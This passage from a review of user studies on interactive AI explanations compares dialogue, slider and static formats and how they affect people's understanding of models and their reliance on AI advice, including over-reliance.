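Zhang and colleagues also deliberately chose images for which the best classifier had the most reasonable explanation, such as one that highlighted the cat's head and body but not the background. Anyone who picked the most plausible explanation would therefore be right. This choice made sense for their aim, which was to learn whether people could use explanations that contained useful information. Average trust in the explanations rose by almost 0.8 points on a 7-point scale after the conversations, but the experiment did not test whether people would also have come to trust a bad explanation.

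### Choosing questions instead of reading a report

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of giving people the same information about a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group picked questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. The other group read the same answers in a report.

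The researchers measured understanding by simulation, in which participants predicted the model's output rather than the person's true income. Participants first did this without any help, which showed how well they could predict by intuition alone. Next they studied slightly altered versions of the same cases with explanations, and after each one they predicted the output for another variation. Finally, they predicted the output for the original cases again, without explanations.

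The two groups did about equally well at the start, but the people who had chosen their own questions did significantly better at the end (p ≈ 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of this group would outscore a randomly chosen reader of the report about 65% of the time. This is better evidence that interaction helps than the study with the human expert, because both groups could read the same answers. Röber and colleagues, by contrast, found that no type of explanation significantly helped people predict the output of a house-price model.

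The groups did not differ significantly, however, in the predictions they made straight after each explanation, in how well they felt they understood the model, or in their confidence. The exclusions are also a concern, because the study recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. One reason for exclusion was justifying the final predictions by "work-life balance", a random detail that the researchers had added to each case and that had no effect on the model. Citing it may show inattention, but it also suggests that the person had not understood the model, so the exclusions could have removed some of the failures the study was meant to count. The sizes of the remaining groups (53 and 54) give no sign that the exclusions favoured either format.

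Among people who chose their own questions, those who improved most asked more questions about individual features, and typically began by asking which features mattered most. Mindlin and colleagues suggest that systems should lead users from an overview to the details. However, the comparison covers only 15 people who improved a lot and 15 who didn't, and keener participants may have both asked more questions and learned more.

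### Sliders with a faithful model

The largest experiment compared interactive explanations with static ones in three tasks, with 1,296 people in each (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021, *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*). Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or what someone's profession was from a short biography. People with static explanations saw the model's prediction and coloured highlights on the features that had counted for or against it. People with interactive explanations could also change a defendant's details with sliders and menus, or delete words from a biography, and see the model's new prediction.

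The interactive explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in any task or reduce agreement with wrong predictions. In the pretrial task, people who had interactive explanations throughout agreed with wrong predictions more than any other group, though not significantly more than people with static explanations. People in the interactive conditions took about 12 minutes, and the others took 7. Those in the interactive conditions were also more likely to call the assistance useful in both tasks about defendants.

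Liu and colleagues used linear models, in which each feature has a fixed weight, much like the bank's formula. The weights on the screen came directly from the model and the changed predictions came from running it, so unfaithful explanations cannot account for the poor results. People who could test the model still accepted its mistakes about as often as people with static highlights.

The sliders may also have directed attention to the wrong features. In the pretrial task, people who had used them were more likely to name age and type of offence among the features that most influenced their predictions, and less likely to name prior convictions, which were among the best predictors. In the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. The paper warns that interaction might reinforce human biases. But race was one of the three features most strongly related to reoffending in that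 dataset, so some participants may have learned from the model to rely on it.

In a pilot study with 15 people, participants tended either to ignore the controls or to play with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do." Liu and colleagues responded by adding a video demonstration and a reminder of how often the participant had used the controls. These additions may have increased use of the controls, but a person can move many sliders without asking whether the prediction is right.

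### Why the results differ

The four studies differ in who or what answered, what people had to do, and what the researchers compared.

| Study | Source of the answers | Compared with | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Human expert | Reading | Choosing the best classifier | Better |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Preset questions | A report with the same answers | Predicting the model's output | Better |
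| Liu and colleagues | Sliders and deletable words | Static highlights | Accuracy, agreement with wrong advice | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues | Dashboard, script or language model | No explanation | Accuracy, reliance | Lower self-reliance, no significant difference in accuracy |

What the studies measured probably explains most of their disagreement. Both studies with good results tested whether people understood an explanation or a model, and both with poor results tested whether people made better decisions. People can understand a model without making better decisions. An officer who knows the bank's formula by heart can predict every refusal, but she can't tell from the formula which refused applicants would have repaid. For that she needs information it lacks, such as the brother's guarantee. In the loan study and both tasks about defendants, people saw the same details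 as the model, so they had little besides general knowledge to help them catch its mistakes. CoExplain's users likewise became better at predicting a model after editing it, while the model became less accurate on the original kind of data.

Seeing the model's predictions and highlights made people significantly more accurate in the biography task, but no form of assistance did so in the tasks about defendants. This may be because people know what teachers and surgeons write about themselves and can judge whether a highlighted word is a good reason for a prediction, while few have a comparable sense of who will miss a court date.

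The effect of the explainer is harder to isolate, because no study has compared a human expert, a script and a language model on the same task. An expert can notice that someone has misread a heatmap, while a script can only offer the next item on its menu. A language model can answer freely, but users can also ask for its opinion, and users of the loan agent sometimes asked whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy. If the agent replied by repeating the prediction it was explaining, it could have sounded like a second adviser who agreed with the first. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier findings that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without checking their accuracy or logic. This tendency may also have contributed to the agent's poor result. Persuasive wording alone seems a less likely cause, since GPT-4o's more persuasive explanations did not clearly increase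 reliance in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues.

The loan study also had no group with a static explanation, so the fall in self-reliance from 0.57 to 0.29 could be an effect of explanations in general rather than of interaction. Studies of static explanations have found the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included similar examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that listed only features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them. This difference was not significant, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations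 helped people tell right advice from wrong. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis that found no significant difference in people's performance with and without explanations of an AI model's advice.

Together with Liu and colleagues' results, this suggests that explanations often make people follow advice more, whether it is right or wrong, and that interaction does not reliably correct this. There is much less evidence that interactive explanations cause more overreliance than static ones.

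### Designs that make people check

In 2023, Miller proposed a different use of explanations, called evaluative AI, in which the system provides evidence for and against the decision a person is considering. An officer who leans towards refusing the applicant would see that the size of the loan supports refusal and the clean credit history counts against it. She would have to weigh the two herself, which should make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking.

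The evaluative chat in the loan study was an attempt at this. Participants had named the three details that most influenced their first decision, and these guided the conversation. The chat offered to show how one of the details affected creditworthiness in general, and after a SHAP chart it compared participants' reasons with the model's.

The evaluative chat did not produce significantly better reliance or higher trust than the ordinary scripted chat. Relative self-reliance was 0.26 with the evaluative chat and 0.23 with the ordinary one, and relative AI reliance was 0.52 and 0.60. When people had at first disagreed with the model, their final answer was right 55% of the time with the evaluative chat and 52% with the ordinary one. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

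The result is weak evidence against evaluative AI, because the chat implemented only part of the idea. People still saw the model's recommendation before they weighed the evidence, and the chat judged their reasons by comparing them with the model's. If an officer correctly approves a loan because of the clean credit history, and the model wrongly recommends refusing it because of the loan's size, the chat's feedback would be that she overlooked the most important factor. A fairer test would withhold the recommendation and present evidence on both sides, including some that does not come from the model, so that people could notice what the model misses.

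Cognitive forcing is a more direct way to make people think. It uses interface features to interrupt quick acceptance of advice, for instance by hiding an explanation until the person has committed to an answer. A 2021 study by Buçinca and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that such features reduced overreliance. But committing to an answer first is evidently not enough. Everyone in the loan study did so, and the groups with explanations still gave up most of their right answers when the advice was wrong. In the experiment on university students by Spillner and colleagues, deciding first even made people more likely to accept a wrong prediction. These studies do not contradict the 2021 finding, because forcing can take other forms, but they make it risky to assume that any pause for thought will help.

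People may need something to check the advice against as well as a reason to check it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who used the AI system's explanations more reported relying more on the system, while those who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the system. These are correlations, so it may be that sceptical people prefer to look at the evidence. But they fit the experiment with Theta, in which links to sources reduced agreement with wrong answers and explanations did not. The deliberation system that Ma and colleagues tested, which improved people's decisions, also had them assess each case for themselves.

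Another approach is to show explanations supporting the AI's advice only when a user's trust is low. *Adjust for Trust* hypothesizes that these explanations will then do more good than harm, because the user is likely to reject correct advice and to read the explanation critically. A bank that adopted this approach would have to estimate each officer's trust from case to case. It would also be using explanations to increase agreement with the AI, which helps only if the advice is usually right.

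### The illusion of explanatory depth

He and colleagues suggest that the overreliance in their study comes from an illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People tend to think they understand everyday mechanisms, such as zips, in much more detail than they do. When asked to write out step by step how one works, they notice the gaps in their understanding and rate it lower.

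Interactive explanations could plausibly create the same illusion. An officer who has looked at a chart, tried a few changes and got a clear answer to each question may feel that she knows how the model works. She may then accept its advice because she thinks she would have noticed a problem. Similarly, in Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations made people much more confident in their predictions of its answers but hardly more accurate.

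The evidence in the loan study comes from correlations between participants' ratings and their behaviour:

| | Correlation with relative AI reliance | Correlation with relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the features | 0.10 | −0.29 |
| Found the explanations useful | 0.23 | −0.30 |
| Trusted the system | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| Their reasons matched the model's | 0.27 | −0.30 |

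(The 0.10 is not significant.)

People who felt they understood the features were more likely to give up a right answer for wrong advice, and so were people whose reasons actually matched the model's. The first result is what we would expect from the illusion. But if a false sense of understanding were the cause, people with more real understanding should have resisted wrong advice at least as well as others. The last row is a poor measure of understanding, though, because it records which details people used in their own decisions. An officer who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly.

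The agent's users do not fit the theory well either. They gave up their right answers most often, so they should have had the strongest illusion. But the groups did not differ significantly in how complete, clear or useful they found the explanations, and the agent's users tended to trust the system slightly less than the other groups with explanations. Participants filled in the questionnaires after the ten loans, so their reliance on the system could also have come before their sense of understanding it. Someone who had followed the advice throughout might have said that she understood the system partly to make sense of her own choices.

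People may instead have deferred to the model because they had just spent several minutes reading arguments for its decision, because the extra work had tired them, or because they assumed that a system with so many explanations must be accurate. Interaction also does not always produce the illusion. In the study by Mindlin and colleagues, people who chose their own questions understood the model better without feeling that they did.

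Researchers could test whether an illusion of understanding causes overreliance by having people explain the model, which exposes the illusion. After using the chat, half of the participants would write down how the model reached its recommendation and predict its output for two or three changed applications. The other half would spend the same time on an unrelated task. Everyone would rate their understanding before and after the task, then make their final decision. If the theory is right, the group that explained the model should lower their ratings and keep more of their right answers than the other group when the advice is wrong. If they lower their ratings but follow wrong advice just as often, something else is causing the overreliance.
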